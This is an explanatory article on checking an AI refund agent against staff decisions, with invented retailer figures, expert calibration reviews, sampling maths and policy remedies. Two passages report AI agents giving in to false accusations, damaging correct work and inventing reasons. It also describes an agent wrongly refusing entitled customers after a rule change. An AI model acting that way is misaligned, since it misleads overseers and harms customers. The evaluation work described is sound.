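Selective labels can also let a bad rule persist. A clerk who rejects every large claim without a photo never finds out when a rejected customer was honest. Staff remember the false claims they occasionally pay, so the rule seems to work whether or not it does.

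### Randomized designs that help

When a mistaken refund costs little, the retailer can pay a random sample of the disputed claims to learn how many are false, though a court couldn't release defendants at random for the same purpose. Suppose the retailer pays 50 claims that the photo rule would reject, asks for the goods back, and finds that five of the claims were false. The estimated fraud rate among such claims is then 10%, give or take 8 percentage points. At an average of $300 per claim, the experiment costs at most $15,000 in refunds, and much of that goes to customers who deserved it.

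When a person must make every decision, a company can instead randomize whether that person sees the AI's advice in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges chose between releasing each person without payment and requiring cash bail. They saw a risk-scoring tool's recommendation in a random half of the cases.

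Nobody can observe how a person held to cash bail would have behaved if released without it, so neither group's total error rate is known. The difference between the two rates can still be calculated, because random assignment gives both groups the same expected share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. We can count how many of these people were released without bail in each group. If judges with the tool release more of them, they must require unnecessary bail from correspondingly fewer.

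The tool did not significantly change the judges' error rate, although it brought their decisions slightly closer to its recommendations. If it had decided alone, it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did, and so would the language model Llama 3. The method gives only a range for an AI acting alone, because judges made the decisions in both groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Llama 3 is far weaker than current models.

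Differences between staff members can also help if requests are assigned at random, because a lenient clerk's approvals then show the outcomes of the kinds of cases that a strict clerk rejects. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method of this sort in 2017. It fails when everyone follows the same rule, because then nobody approves the cases that the rule rejects.

If no experiment is possible, experts can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and treats them as informed guesses, separate from known outcomes.

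### Does the policy's owner endorse the rule, and is it lawful?

Even if staff already follow the rule, the person responsible for the refund policy has to accept or reject it, ideally after seeing the results of the random payments. If 10% of the claims it rejects are false, the rule turns away nine honest customers for every false claim it stops. That person might decide that this is too many and have staff ask for a photo instead of rejecting the claim.

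The retailer's lawyers also need to see the rule. Customers may have a legal right to a refund for faulty goods, and the retailer may not be allowed to require a photo before giving one. In many countries, a rule can also be unlawful if it disadvantages an ethnic group, an age group or disabled people without good reason, even if it never mentions them.

If the owner and the lawyers approve the rule, the agent was missing an instruction, and the 96 cases show the effect of leaving it out. If either rejects the rule, the agent was right to approve those requests and the staff were wrong.

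### When the unstated rule is prejudice

Suppose the notes had instead suggested that staff reject large claims without a photo when the customer's name sounds foreign. The policy would still support the agent, staff would still agree with one another, the condition would still predict new decisions, and changing the name would still change the result. The first four questions therefore can't be used to distinguish a shared prejudice from a sensible precaution, and the only way to do so is to consult the policy's owner and the law.

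Treating these customers fairly would lower the agent's agreement rate. Each correct approval would be recorded as an agent-only approval and widen the approval gap, so a manager might conclude that the agent was too generous. If an engineer then trained the agent on the staff's decisions, it would learn their prejudice, and the agreement rate would rise.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose method has a model learn from experts wherever they are consistent, acknowledge that decisions alone can't show whether the experts share knowledge or a bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that when two groups of patients have different recorded rates of a disease, the records alone can't show whether the groups differ or the doctors are biased. Finding out usually takes domain experts or a planned experiment.

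De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest looking for signs of bias by comparing how often a model trained on the experts' decisions predicts each outcome for different groups. A large difference is a reason to investigate but not proof of bias. Their method learns only from near-unanimous decisions, so it is fairly safe against a bias that changes only some decisions, but it would learn a bias strong enough to decide almost every case.

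Many real rules fall between a precaution and a prejudice. The photo rule doesn't mention where customers come from, but recent immigrants are likely to have new accounts, so it may mostly affect them. The retailer can change the names on some requests to see whether staff apply the rule equally. Even if they do, honest immigrants may lose refunds more often than other honest customers. The owner should then ask whether a rule that affects customers more evenly, such as requiring a photo for every claim over $200, would stop as much fraud.

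The people who judge the rule should include some from outside the department, because colleagues who share a prejudice are likely to endorse it.

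## Reviewing a sample of cases with domain experts

Before deciding whether to endorse the photo rule, the owner of the invented retailer's refund policy should hear from refund experts in a calibration review. The review also covers the 620 new-account requests on which the agent and staff agreed, because the retailer hasn't yet checked those decisions and some may be wrong too.

### Who takes part, and when

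Three experts are probably enough for a retailer of this size, such as an experienced refund clerk, a fraud investigator and somebody from another department. The policy's owner also attends, to explain the policy's purpose and decide what the experts can't settle. An engineer without a vote can explain what information the agent had. A facilitator, also without a vote, chooses the cases, runs the discussion and writes the minutes.

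*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labor. The people who write a policy have the final say on what it means. Below them, trained specialists label a reference set, and Pinterest checks its ordinary reviewers and AI models against it.

A monthly review is reasonable for a new agent, and a quarterly one may be enough once several reviews in a row have found nothing new. An extra review is warranted after a change to the agent or the policy, a run of complaints, or a new kind of request. Pinterest also starts one when kappa among its reviewers is low, because that suggests an ambiguous policy or poor training. Dobi and colleagues describe an automatic alarm for Pinterest's estimates of how much of what users see breaks the rules. It alerts the person on duty when a weekly figure moves by more than the smallest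 change the system can reliably detect, typically 5% to 6.5% of the figure's usual level. The retailer could set a similar alarm on each segment's approval gap.

### From blind judgments to minutes

The facilitator prepares a file for each case with the documents and the policy version that applied at the time, and leaves out the AI's and the human's decisions. The experts start with a few practice cases. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tried their criteria for how safely chatbots respond to users with psychosis on three practice prompts, and reworded the criteria on which raters disagreed. Two raters then made 448 yes-or-no judgments each, with a kappa of 0.80, and discussed only those on which they differed.

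At the retailer, the review of each case could go as follows:

1. Each expert reads the file alone and chooses "approve", "reject" or "the policy doesn't settle this", noting the fact and the rule behind the choice.
2. The facilitator locks these answers, then shows the two original decisions in random order without saying which is the agent's.
3. The experts discuss the case if their answers differ. They may change their minds, but their first answers stay on record.
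4. The facilitator reveals which decision was the agent's, and the experts agree on the cause of any error.

The experts judge each case before they see either decision, so that neither one anchors them. They then see both decisions without being told which is the agent's, which prevents them from being harsher or more forgiving towards a machine. Writing style can still reveal which decision is the agent's, since the agent writes fluent paragraphs and a busy clerk writes "no rcpt", so the facilitator should put both sides' reasons into the same short form.

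The agent's original log is better evidence of its reasons than anything it says when confronted. An agent told it made a mistake may well agree and invent a reason. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* found that false accusations led the worst of 14 models to damage correct work in 60% of runs.

The minutes might record one of the policy gaps like this:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Question | Do the 30 days run from purchase or delivery? |
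| First answers | Two experts chose delivery, one chose purchase |
| Recommendation | Delivery, because customers can't inspect goods before they arrive |
| Dissent | The fraud investigator prefers purchase, because the retailer can't always prove when a parcel arrived |
| Owner and deadline | Head of returns, two weeks |

If nobody is responsible for the question, the same disagreement will come back next month. The dissent is worth keeping because it predicts how the decision might fail. If customers start disputing delivery dates, the retailer will know which argument to reconsider.

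### Majority vote, discussion or a senior adjudicator

When experts differ, the panel can take a majority vote, talk until everyone agrees, or let a senior colleague decide. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the first two on 1,958 photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists separately graded each image for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They then discussed every image they had graded differently until all three agreed.

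Working alone, the specialists had found 74.4% to 82.1% of the cases that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse. Their majority vote found 88.1%. A specialist who is the only one to notice something can be outvoted, but in a discussion they can point it out to the others. Details in these images are easy to miss. When three general ophthalmologists graded the same images in a separate comparison, the most common reason for errors in their majority vote was overlooking tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

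The discussions also revealed that, when looking for a related condition, some specialists had followed an unstated rule of counting fatty deposits up to twice as far from the center of vision as the protocol allowed. The panel agreed on more precise boundaries between grades, which resolved many of the remaining disagreements.

The comparison favors discussion because the consensus served as the correct answer. A specialist who gave in to two persuasive colleagues would count as corrected. The panel also never discussed images on which all three had agreed, so any errors they shared went uncorrected.

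Voting is cheaper, but it helps less when people make the same mistakes. If three people each get 10% of cases wrong independently, their majority vote gets 2.8% wrong, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues found that a majority of three reviewers was 3.6 points more accurate than a single reviewer. Shared mistakes could explain the smaller gain, but so could a low single-reviewer error rate, which Pinterest doesn't publish.

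Having a senior adjudicator read only the disputed cases saves time, but the hardest decisions then depend on one person. In Krause and colleagues' study, each specialist missed at least 18% of the serious cases when working alone. An adjudicator who can read both sides' reasons may do better, though the study didn't test this.

For the retailer, I would accept the experts' first answers when they are unanimous, have them discuss the rest, and send the policy's owner any question about what the policy should say. The discussion can take place online. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, panels that settled disagreements online reached nearly the same grades as the standard procedure, with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. They needed fewer rounds when the form included questions about specific features of the image. A refund form could likewise have reviewers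 record whether the damage matches the customer's description before they give a verdict.

### How a review can go wrong

Experts may defer to the most senior panel member. Locking each expert's first answer before discussion shows who later changed their answer, and having the most junior expert speak first helps reduce deference. If a senior expert initially disagrees with both colleagues in 20 cases and the panel adopts the senior's answer in 18 of them, the senior may know more, or the colleagues may be deferring. The facilitator can find out which by sending some of those cases to an outside expert.

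Labeling standards can also change during a project. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), experts labeled pairs of Chinese government directives by what the later one did to the earlier one. At first, they were told to mark a pair as unrelated only if the subjects clearly differed. The final rulebook counted a pair as related only if both directives governed the same program. Two coders who relabeled 119 pairs under the final rulebook agreed with each other on 88.2% of them about whether the directives were related. They agreed with the original labels on only about 43% to 45%, which would have looked like coder error to anyone who didn't know that the rule had changed.

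The change there was deliberate, but a panel can also become stricter without noticing. The retailer can check for this by having the experts rejudge the same set of about 30 old cases at each review, without seeing their earlier answers. If they approve fewer of these cases than before under the same policy, the panel has become stricter.

Fatigue is a risk because the work is repetitive. The review described below covers 280 cases, which at five minutes each would take each expert more than 23 hours. The facilitator should spread the cases over many short sessions and shuffle them so that tiredness doesn't affect one kind of request more than another. Repeating a few of the morning's cases in the afternoon would show whether the experts still decide them the same way.

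Some experts will still disagree no matter how well the review is run. Chang and colleagues wrote a training packet with 90 worked examples, including both coders' original labels and written reasons. They then tested two newly trained coders on pairs chosen to be difficult, and the two had a kappa of 0.52 across the five labels. When the retailer's experts remain split on a case, the retailer shouldn't count it as an error by either the AI or the human. If there are many such cases, it can calculate the error rates separately from each expert's verdicts and report the range.

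Agreement among the experts doesn't prove that they are right either. Tian and colleagues note that reviewers who agree with each other but not with the reference set are probably all misreading the policy in the same way. An expert panel has no higher reviewer to catch such a shared mistake. The retailer's closest substitute is the random payments described earlier, which show how many of the rejected claims were false.

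### Which cases to review

Because the review also has to find shared errors, the sample includes cases on which the agent and staff agreed. Suppose the retailer's experts review these new-account requests:

| Invented refund example: new accounts | Requests | Reviewed | Both sides wrong | Each reviewed case stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 180 | 180 | – | 1 request |
| Agreed approvals | 390 | 60 | 6 | 6.5 requests |
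| Agreed rejections | 230 | 40 | 2 | 5.75 requests |

This is a stratified sample: the retailer divides the cases into groups and draws from each at a different rate. It includes every disagreement because there are few of them and, in most, at least one side is probably wrong. Within each of the other two groups, the facilitator has to choose cases at random. Picking the agreed cases that looked odd would find more errors, but nobody could then estimate the total number of errors.

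The last column gives the weights. Six wrong decisions in the sample of 60 agreed approvals represent 6 × 6.5 = 39 among all agreed approvals, and two in the sample of 40 agreed rejections represent 2 × 5.75 = 11.5 among all agreed rejections. We therefore estimate about 50 shared errors among the 620 requests on which the agent and staff agreed.

Pinterest uses the same principle on a larger scale. Dobi and colleagues sample content more often if a model gives it a high risk score or many people have seen it, and then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. But when they favored risky items much more strongly in a simulation, the margin of error almost tripled because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

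A small sample in which the experts find no errors is only mildly reassuring. If they read 100 of the 8,880 agreed requests from older accounts and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 3%. That would mean about 270 shared errors, nearly as many as the 320 disagreements in that segment.

### How often the agent and the staff are wrong

Suppose the experts confirm the coders' tally of the 180 disagreements: 38 agent errors, 28 human errors, 18 policy gaps and 96 cases that depend on the photo rule. If the policy's owner endorses the rule, the agent was wrong in those 96 cases; otherwise, the staff were wrong. The 18 policy gaps count against neither side but stay in the total of 800.

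| Invented refund example: new accounts | Photo rule endorsed | Photo rule rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong | 38 + 96 + 50.5 = 184.5 (**23.1%**) | 38 + 50.5 = 88.5 (**11.1%**) |
| Staff wrong | 28 + 50.5 = 78.5 (**9.8%**) | 28 + 96 + 50.5 = 174.5 (**21.8%**) |

The results need reweighting because the sample overrepresents disagreements. With the rule endorsed, the agent was wrong in 142 of the 280 cases the experts read (51%), but the rate is that high only because of this oversampling. Leaving out the agreed cases would make the staff's error rate look too low, at 28 out of 800 (3.5%), about a third of the better estimate.

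The uncertainty comes from the two groups that the experts only sampled. If N is the size of a group, n the number reviewed and p the share found wrong, the 95% margin for the number of shared errors is roughly:

1.96 × √(sum over both groups of N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/n) = 31

The number of shared errors is therefore about 50, give or take 31, so each error rate in the table has a margin of 3.9 percentage points. The formula is rough when there are so few errors. For the agreed rejections alone, an exact calculation from 2 errors in 40 gives a range of 0.6% to 17%. Reviewing 280 agreed cases instead of 100 would halve the overall margin but take each expert 15 more hours.

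The difference between the agent's and the staff's error rates is more certain than either rate, because a shared error adds one mistake to each side and cancels in the subtraction. The agent is wrong 13.25 percentage points more often than staff if the owner endorses the rule, and 10.75 points less often if the owner rejects it. That decision therefore determines which side looks better, and more sampling would not change that.

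The direction of the errors depends less on the photo rule. Staff approved only 10 requests that the agent rejected, so at least 28 of the 38 agent errors must be wrong approvals. There are also 39 wrong approvals that the agent shared with staff. If the owner rejects the rule, the agent therefore made at least 67 wrong approvals and at most about 22 wrong rejections. If the owner endorses it, the agent made at least 163 wrong approvals. The agent probably has an approval bias either way, but a much smaller one without the rule.

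The table doesn't account for requests that the photo rule covers but on which the agent and staff agreed. These include up to 12 approvals and up to 12 rejections. Endorsing the rule could turn the approvals into errors, and rejecting it could turn the rejections into errors. Either decision could raise both error rates by up to 1.5 points. The experts should judge any such request in their sample twice, once with the rule and once without.

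### Stretching a small review with an AI judge

The panel can't read thousands of requests from older accounts, but another AI model can. Prediction-powered inference, the correction that Arawjo recommends, then uses the experts' verdicts on a random sample to adjust the model's result:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose, with new invented figures, that an AI judge marks the agent's decision as wrong in 5% of all 9,200 requests from older accounts. Experts review a random sample of 400 of these requests. In the sample, the judge marks 24 decisions as wrong (6%) and the experts mark 32 (8%), including 20 that the judge also marked. The judge's rate in the sample is 2 percentage points too low, so adding 2 points to its 5% rate for all requests gives a corrected rate of 7%.

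The experts' sample alone would give 8%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The combined estimate is lower because, based on the judge's verdicts, the sample seems to have contained more errors than usual by chance. Its margin is also smaller, at about 2.0 points, because the experts' verdicts now only measure the judge's mistakes, which vary less than the errors themselves.

A bad judge doesn't bias the result, but it can make the margin of error wider than it would be with the experts' sample alone. Arawjo advises using a judge only if the square of its correlation with human verdicts is at least about 0.4, and here it is 0.49. The accompanying free software, evalstats, requires at least 15 human labels. If the experts' sample isn't random, the correction needs the same kind of weights as before.

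### A blinded review in home-care scheduling

Wang's home-care scheduling study shows what expert review can add to a high agreement rate. An agency that needs to fill a shift may contact hundreds of carers, and an AI agent decides which ones to include. Wang trained a small model on 11,621 recorded decisions by the larger model already used for this, then tested it on another 880. The small model made the same decision in 803 cases, an agreement rate of 0.913, at about a seventh of the cost.

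The recorded decisions came from the larger AI model, so this figure didn't show whether either model was right. The small model approved 23.2% of the carers the larger one had rejected. That seemed unremarkable, because the larger model approved 21.8% of its own earlier rejections when Wang reran it on a sample of the same cases.

A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases in a blinded review. They comprised all 77 disagreements, 49 of the 235 agreed rejections and 66 of the 568 agreed approvals. Wang reweighted the results to represent all 880 cases:

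| Judged by the scheduler | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| False approvals, as a share of carers the scheduler would reject | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| False rejections, as a share of carers the scheduler would approve | 2.4% | 9.8% |

The scheduler sided with the small model in 48 of the 77 disagreements. The small model was slightly more accurate overall, but it was also more likely to approve carers the scheduler would have left out. This tendency hadn't shown up in the comparison with recorded decisions. Whether an agency should prefer the small model depends on how much worse it is to contact an unsuitable carer than to overlook a suitable one.

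Comparing the two models' approval rates would have given an early warning. Wang writes that the disagreements were mostly needless rejections, but the published rates imply that in about 71 of the 77 disagreements, the small model approved a carer whom the larger one had rejected. The small model's approval rate was therefore about 7 points higher. Comparing only the false-approval rates hid this difference because the larger model's reruns changed its decisions in both directions.

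Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed most of the small model's errors. The small model was wrong in 29 of the disagreements, or 3.3% of all cases, but its reweighted error rate was 11.2%. The difference comes from about 70 cases where both models gave the same wrong answer.

These findings all depend on one scheduler's judgment. Another scheduler might have agreed with the larger model more often, and there is no second opinion to show how likely that is. Wang also observes that people generally contact fewer carers than AI models do, even when all the carers are suitable, so some of the "false" approvals may reflect a habit of keeping the list short. The 48–29 result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test doesn't account for many cases coming from the same agencies.

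### OpenAI's policy loop and what followed

Expert review can also improve the policy itself. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a process in which policy experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the wording. They repeat the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI says this cuts policy development from months to hours.

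The speed is an advantage, since a panel of people might need weeks to test each new wording. But the experts examine only discrepancies, so they miss any example that they and GPT-4 both mislabel. A policy repeatedly adjusted to the same few examples can also end up working on those and little else, so the final wording needs a test on new cases.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) developed a version that needs fewer human labels. They had one AI model paraphrase a policy and another label content under both versions. If the labels differed, the wording was probably ambiguous. People reviewed those cases and revised the policy, repeating this until the two sets of labels matched closely (an F1 score above 0.9). This method can find unclear wording before any staff decisions exist. However, the team set aside every case where the labels matched, so they could miss cases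 where the model misunderstood both versions in the same way.

OpenAI has since released models that decide cases using whatever policy they are given. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model matched the expert labels on 46.3% of test items. The test was strict because the model had to be right about several policies at once. With five policies, for example, 86% accuracy on each would give about the same score if errors were independent. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests testing a revised policy with the model before introducing it, to find definitions that are too broad. It also suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

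Clearer wording doesn't solve every problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight current moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, which can be either insults or expressions of pride. It concludes that a visible policy makes it possible to correct a system's failures, but definitions can't replace judgment about context. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that communities also need deliberation and appeals, because a model can only draw on the past. The refund desk has an easier job, but a customer may still have a good reason for a late return that no policy covers, and the retailer will need a person to hear it.

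## Changing the policy or the agent, and measuring again

Suppose the invented retailer's refund policy owner endorses the photo rule after hearing the experts, and the lawyers don't object. Staff will keep rejecting claims over $200 that have no photo and come from accounts less than six months old. The owner adds one exception, for parcels that never arrived, which happens to cover the 12 requests that matched the rule but that staff had approved. The retailer still has to decide where to put the rule and what to do about the disagreements it doesn't explain.

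### Choosing a remedy for each cause

| Invented refund example: new accounts | Cases | What to change | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo rule, now endorsed | 96 | The written policy, then the agent | The agent rejects such claims but treats older accounts as before |
| Agent errors | 38 | The agent's instructions, document reading or access to data | The agent gets new cases of the same kind right |
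| Human errors | 28 | The decisions themselves, and staff training if a mistake recurs | Two staff members agree more often |
| Policy gaps | 18 | The unclear sentence in the policy | Experts working separately give the same answer |
| Errors that agent and staff share | About 50 | Both the agent and staff practice | The next sample of agreed cases contains fewer errors |

The photo rule belongs in the written policy first. If an engineer adds it only to the agent's instructions, it remains an unstated rule because staff and customers can't read those instructions. Publishing it also lets honest customers know to send a photo.

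The next choice is whether to put the rule in the agent's instructions or enforce it with ordinary code. Account age, claim size and the presence of a photo are recorded facts, so code can check them without error. Deciding whether a pair of boots shows "heavy wear" takes interpretation, so that rule has to stay in the agent's instructions or be applied by a person.

Code can enforce part of a policy, as it did for the two policies that Cao audited. The shop's software made 32 checks on what an agent entered. Once an agent had changed an order, the order was no longer "pending" and the software blocked any further change. The airline's software made 18 checks, and its policy included two warnings to agents that the system wouldn't verify whether a customer qualified. Cao suspects that complicated policies are harder to turn into checks. Code is also rigid and will reject an honest customer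 whose camera is broken, so customers need a way to reach a person.

Rewording the instructions can't fix every agent error. If the agent approves late returns because it misreads dates, a program that compares the dates will do more than a firmer instruction. General instructions are even less effective. In the call-centre study, telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

Differences of judgment are best left to people when the stakes justify the cost of human review. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting an agent's actions by risk and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, informs a person about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before risky or irreversible ones. Refund decisions are hard to place on this scale. The retailer can rarely recover money from a fraudster, while it can easily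 reverse a wrong rejection, but only if the customer complains. AWS also suggests a time limit, after which an unanswered request goes to a second reviewer or gets a safe default answer. The policy's owner would have to decide whether that default should protect the retailer or the customer.

### One sentence in the policy or a patch for every case

The airline benchmark that Cao audited is an example of correcting individual cases without changing the policy. Its makers released a new version, tau3-bench, in 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* says that many of the fixes came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and from other contributors. Cao compared the two versions and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed, including all seven that depended on an unclear clause, but the policy text was identical.

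Two of the revised tasks involve the same gap in the policy. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but lets any customer change cabin, and it doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flights. In one task, the simulated customer now asks to upgrade and then change the flights, and the official answer allows both. In the other, the customer now refuses any upgrade, and the official answer is to deny the flight change.

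Cao calls these opposite positions on one clause, but a rule that allows the workaround only when the customer asks for it would produce both answers. The policy contains no such rule, so the next person who writes a task has to guess it. Cao proposes adding a sentence that forbids agents from suggesting an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer requests it. That would cover both tasks, although it governs only what an agent may suggest. A complete fix would also make explicit that upgraded tickets count as ordinary ones.

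Another option is to drop faulty tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50, leaving out those with wrong answers or unclear descriptions. This is reasonable for ranking models. A retailer can remove an ambiguous request from its test set, but customers will keep sending similar ones, and the retailer can't script their messages to avoid the ambiguity.

A patch is reasonable when one customer has an odd problem that may never recur. A manager can decide the case in a minute, and a general rule based on it alone could easily be wrong. The retailer can record the decision and the reason, then ask the owner for a rule if the same reason comes up again.

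### Storing a correction with the case behind it

An older method, ripple-down rules, builds general rules out of single corrections. Paul Compton devised it for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. As *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) explains, the method assumes that experts reason implicitly but are good at pointing out what makes one case different from another. The program decides each case, and the expert steps in only when it is wrong, giving the right conclusion and the features of the case that justify it. The program stores this correction, with the case, as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer.

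The refund rules would look like this:

- Approve a request that meets the written conditions.
  - *Except* if the account is under six months old, the claim is over $200 and there is no photo: reject.
    - *Except* if the parcel never arrived: approve.

The program goes down the list as long as each rule's conditions hold, then applies the last rule that fits. A $300 claim from a new account for a missing parcel reaches the third rule, so the program approves it. The same claim from a four-year-old account stops at the first rule.

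A correction can affect only cases that reach the rule it amends. The stored case shows why the exception exists, and anyone who later edits the rules can check that this case is still decided correctly.

The drawback is that exceptions accumulate. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes a question-interpreting system with exceptions nested five levels deep. An expert may also have to make the same correction in several branches.

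Newer systems use language models to turn corrections into rules. *RuleChef* (2026) gives a model the corrections, any user comments and the existing rules. It prompts the model for a small set of rules that handles every correction, keeps what already works and applies to unseen text. People can edit the rules. A language model decides a case itself only when no rule applies and the user has allowed it to.

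*SynAct* (2026) pools many mistakes before anyone writes a rule, because one mistake doesn't show whether the problem recurs. It collects decisions after which two attempts at the same task ended differently, and gives them all at once to an expert, which may be another model. The expert counts how many cases each kind of mistake explains, then writes a convention of two to four lines covering the main mistakes that a fixed rule could prevent.

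A ripple-down correction may miss the next similar case, and a pooled rule may apply to cases it shouldn't. The retailer can guard against both problems by writing one rule from the 96 cases and testing it on new ones. The test should include large claims that older accounts submit without photos, because the rule must not apply to them.

Somebody also has to check each correction before it reaches the agent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* found that false accusations led AI agents to damage correct work, and that stronger models often did so after finding evidence that their work was right. Adding a gate to the surrounding software cut the damage by 74%, though the gate relied on signals from the benchmark that a company might not have. The experts should therefore review any complaint about the refund agent before it is added to the agent's instructions or memory.

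### Why each segment needs a new measurement

Suppose an engineer adds the photo rule to the agent's instructions as a sentence and reruns the agent on the same 10,000 requests.

| Invented refund example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts: agent-only approvals | 170 | 80 |
| New accounts: human-only approvals | 10 | 10 |
| **New accounts: approval gap** | **+20.0 points** | **+8.75 points** |
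| Other accounts: agent-only approvals | 150 | 150 |
| Other accounts: human-only approvals | 170 | 230 |
| **Other accounts: approval gap** | **−0.2 points** | **−0.9 points** |
| All requests: agreement rate | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| All requests: approval gap | +1.4 points | −0.1 points |

Among new accounts, the agent now rejects 90 of the 96 claims that it had wrongly approved under the photo rule. Of the 80 agent-only approvals that remain, six are from those 96 claims and 74 have different causes.

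But the agent also rejects 60 more requests that staff approve, all from older accounts. If these are large claims without a photo, the agent is applying the rule without its condition about account age, so it refuses refunds to customers who are entitled to them under the policy.

The totals don't show this. The agreement rate has risen slightly, and the overall approval gap has almost vanished because excess approvals in one group now cancel excess rejections in the other. A significance test on the total would also support the change. If no other decisions changed, 90 disagreements disappeared and 60 appeared, which gives a McNemar statistic of (90 − 60)² / 150 = 6, above the usual threshold of 3.84. For older accounts alone, the statistic for a lean has risen from 1.25 to 16.8, so the agent now clearly leans towards rejecting them.

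The engineer should also rerun the old version, since the agent doesn't always repeat its decisions. If the old version's human-only approvals vary by 50 or 60 between runs, the new sentence may not be the cause.

US bank regulators recommended a similar comparison in their 2011 guidance on models, reproduced in FDIC (2024). They said a bank that adjusted a model should test both the old and new versions against actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one.

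At the retailer, the obvious next step is to move the rule from the instructions into code. If this returns the older accounts to 170 human-only approvals and catches the last six photo cases, the gap for new accounts will be (74 − 10) / 800, or 8 points. Narrowing it further depends on the other remedies.

### Conditions for letting the agent decide

The owner should set the limits before seeing the new results, because otherwise they may choose limits that the agent has already met. They should set limits for subgroups as well as an overall limit. ETS, for example, allowed its essay scorer a smaller difference from human scores in any subgroup than in the total. The limits below are invented, and the results are from after the rule was moved into code.

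| Release condition | Limit | Other accounts | New accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap | Within 2 points of zero | −0.2: pass | +8.0: fail |
| Staff rejections that the agent approves | At most 8% | 6.5%: pass | 18.5%: fail |
| Staff approvals that the agent rejects | At most 3% | 2.5%: pass | 2.5%: too few cases |

With the rule in its instructions, the agent would have failed the last condition for older accounts, at 3.3%.

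In the last row, both groups have a rate of 2.5%, but only older accounts pass because the whole margin of error must fall within the limit. For older accounts, the margin is 0.4 points. Staff approved only 400 requests from new accounts, so the margin there is 1.5 points and the true rate could be 4%. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about 3,750 approved requests. The minimum number of cases therefore depends on how tight the limit is. For a small segment, the company can collect more cases, accept a looser limit or leave the decisions with staff.

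If experts have reviewed a case, these calculations should use their verdict instead of the staff's. Before each segment is released, experts should also check a random sample of its cases where the AI and staff agreed, to find errors that both made.

The retailer needs two sets of test cases. The first is a frozen set with answers the experts have settled, which nobody uses when writing instructions. Rerunning it after every change shows whether the agent has got worse at anything it used to do well. When the policy changes, the experts have to update the affected answers. The frozen set also becomes outdated, and after dozens of changes the engineers will have tuned the agent to it without meaning to. The second set therefore consists of recent requests that staff have decided without seeing the agent's answers.

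On these results, the retailer could let the agent decide requests from older accounts once the experts have checked the agreed cases, and continue the parallel run for new accounts. It could also let the agent reject new-account requests on its own while staff check every approval. The agent now rejects 336 of the 800 new-account requests, and staff would have approved only 10 of those. Letting the rejections stand would save 42% of the work in this segment, where the agent approves too much, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refused would reach a person only by appealing.

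### When staff no longer decide every case

Once the agent decides alone, staff no longer make the decisions it was compared against, so the agreement rate and approval gap can no longer be measured. The best substitute is to keep sending a random share of requests to staff, hide the agent's answer from them, and treat the staff decision as final.

Suppose the retailer receives 9,200 requests a month from older accounts and sends 5% of them, or 460, to staff. If the agent and staff disagree on about 3.5% of these cases, the monthly approval gap has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. A sudden five-point gap would show up within a month. Measuring the gap to within one point would take about three months.

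Other signals arrive faster but are harder to interpret. The agent's approval rate in each segment can be measured without a reference, but it also changes when customers send different requests. Complaints reveal wrong rejections but almost never wrong approvals, because customers have little reason to complain about an undeserved refund. The retailer has to inspect returned goods to find wrong approvals. It should also keep paying a small random sample of the claims it would refuse.

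Customers will also adapt, for example by claiming $195 when the published threshold is $200, or by submitting fake photos when there is a rule about photos. An early sign would be a growing number of claims from new accounts just below the threshold.

Staff noticed the pattern behind the photo rule because they read hundreds of claims a week. If they stop, they may gradually lose the ability to notice such patterns, and that loss is harder to measure. An agent that follows the current policy isn't instructed to look for new patterns. Reviewing the monthly sample keeps a few people in practice, and a calibration review gives them somewhere to report what they see.

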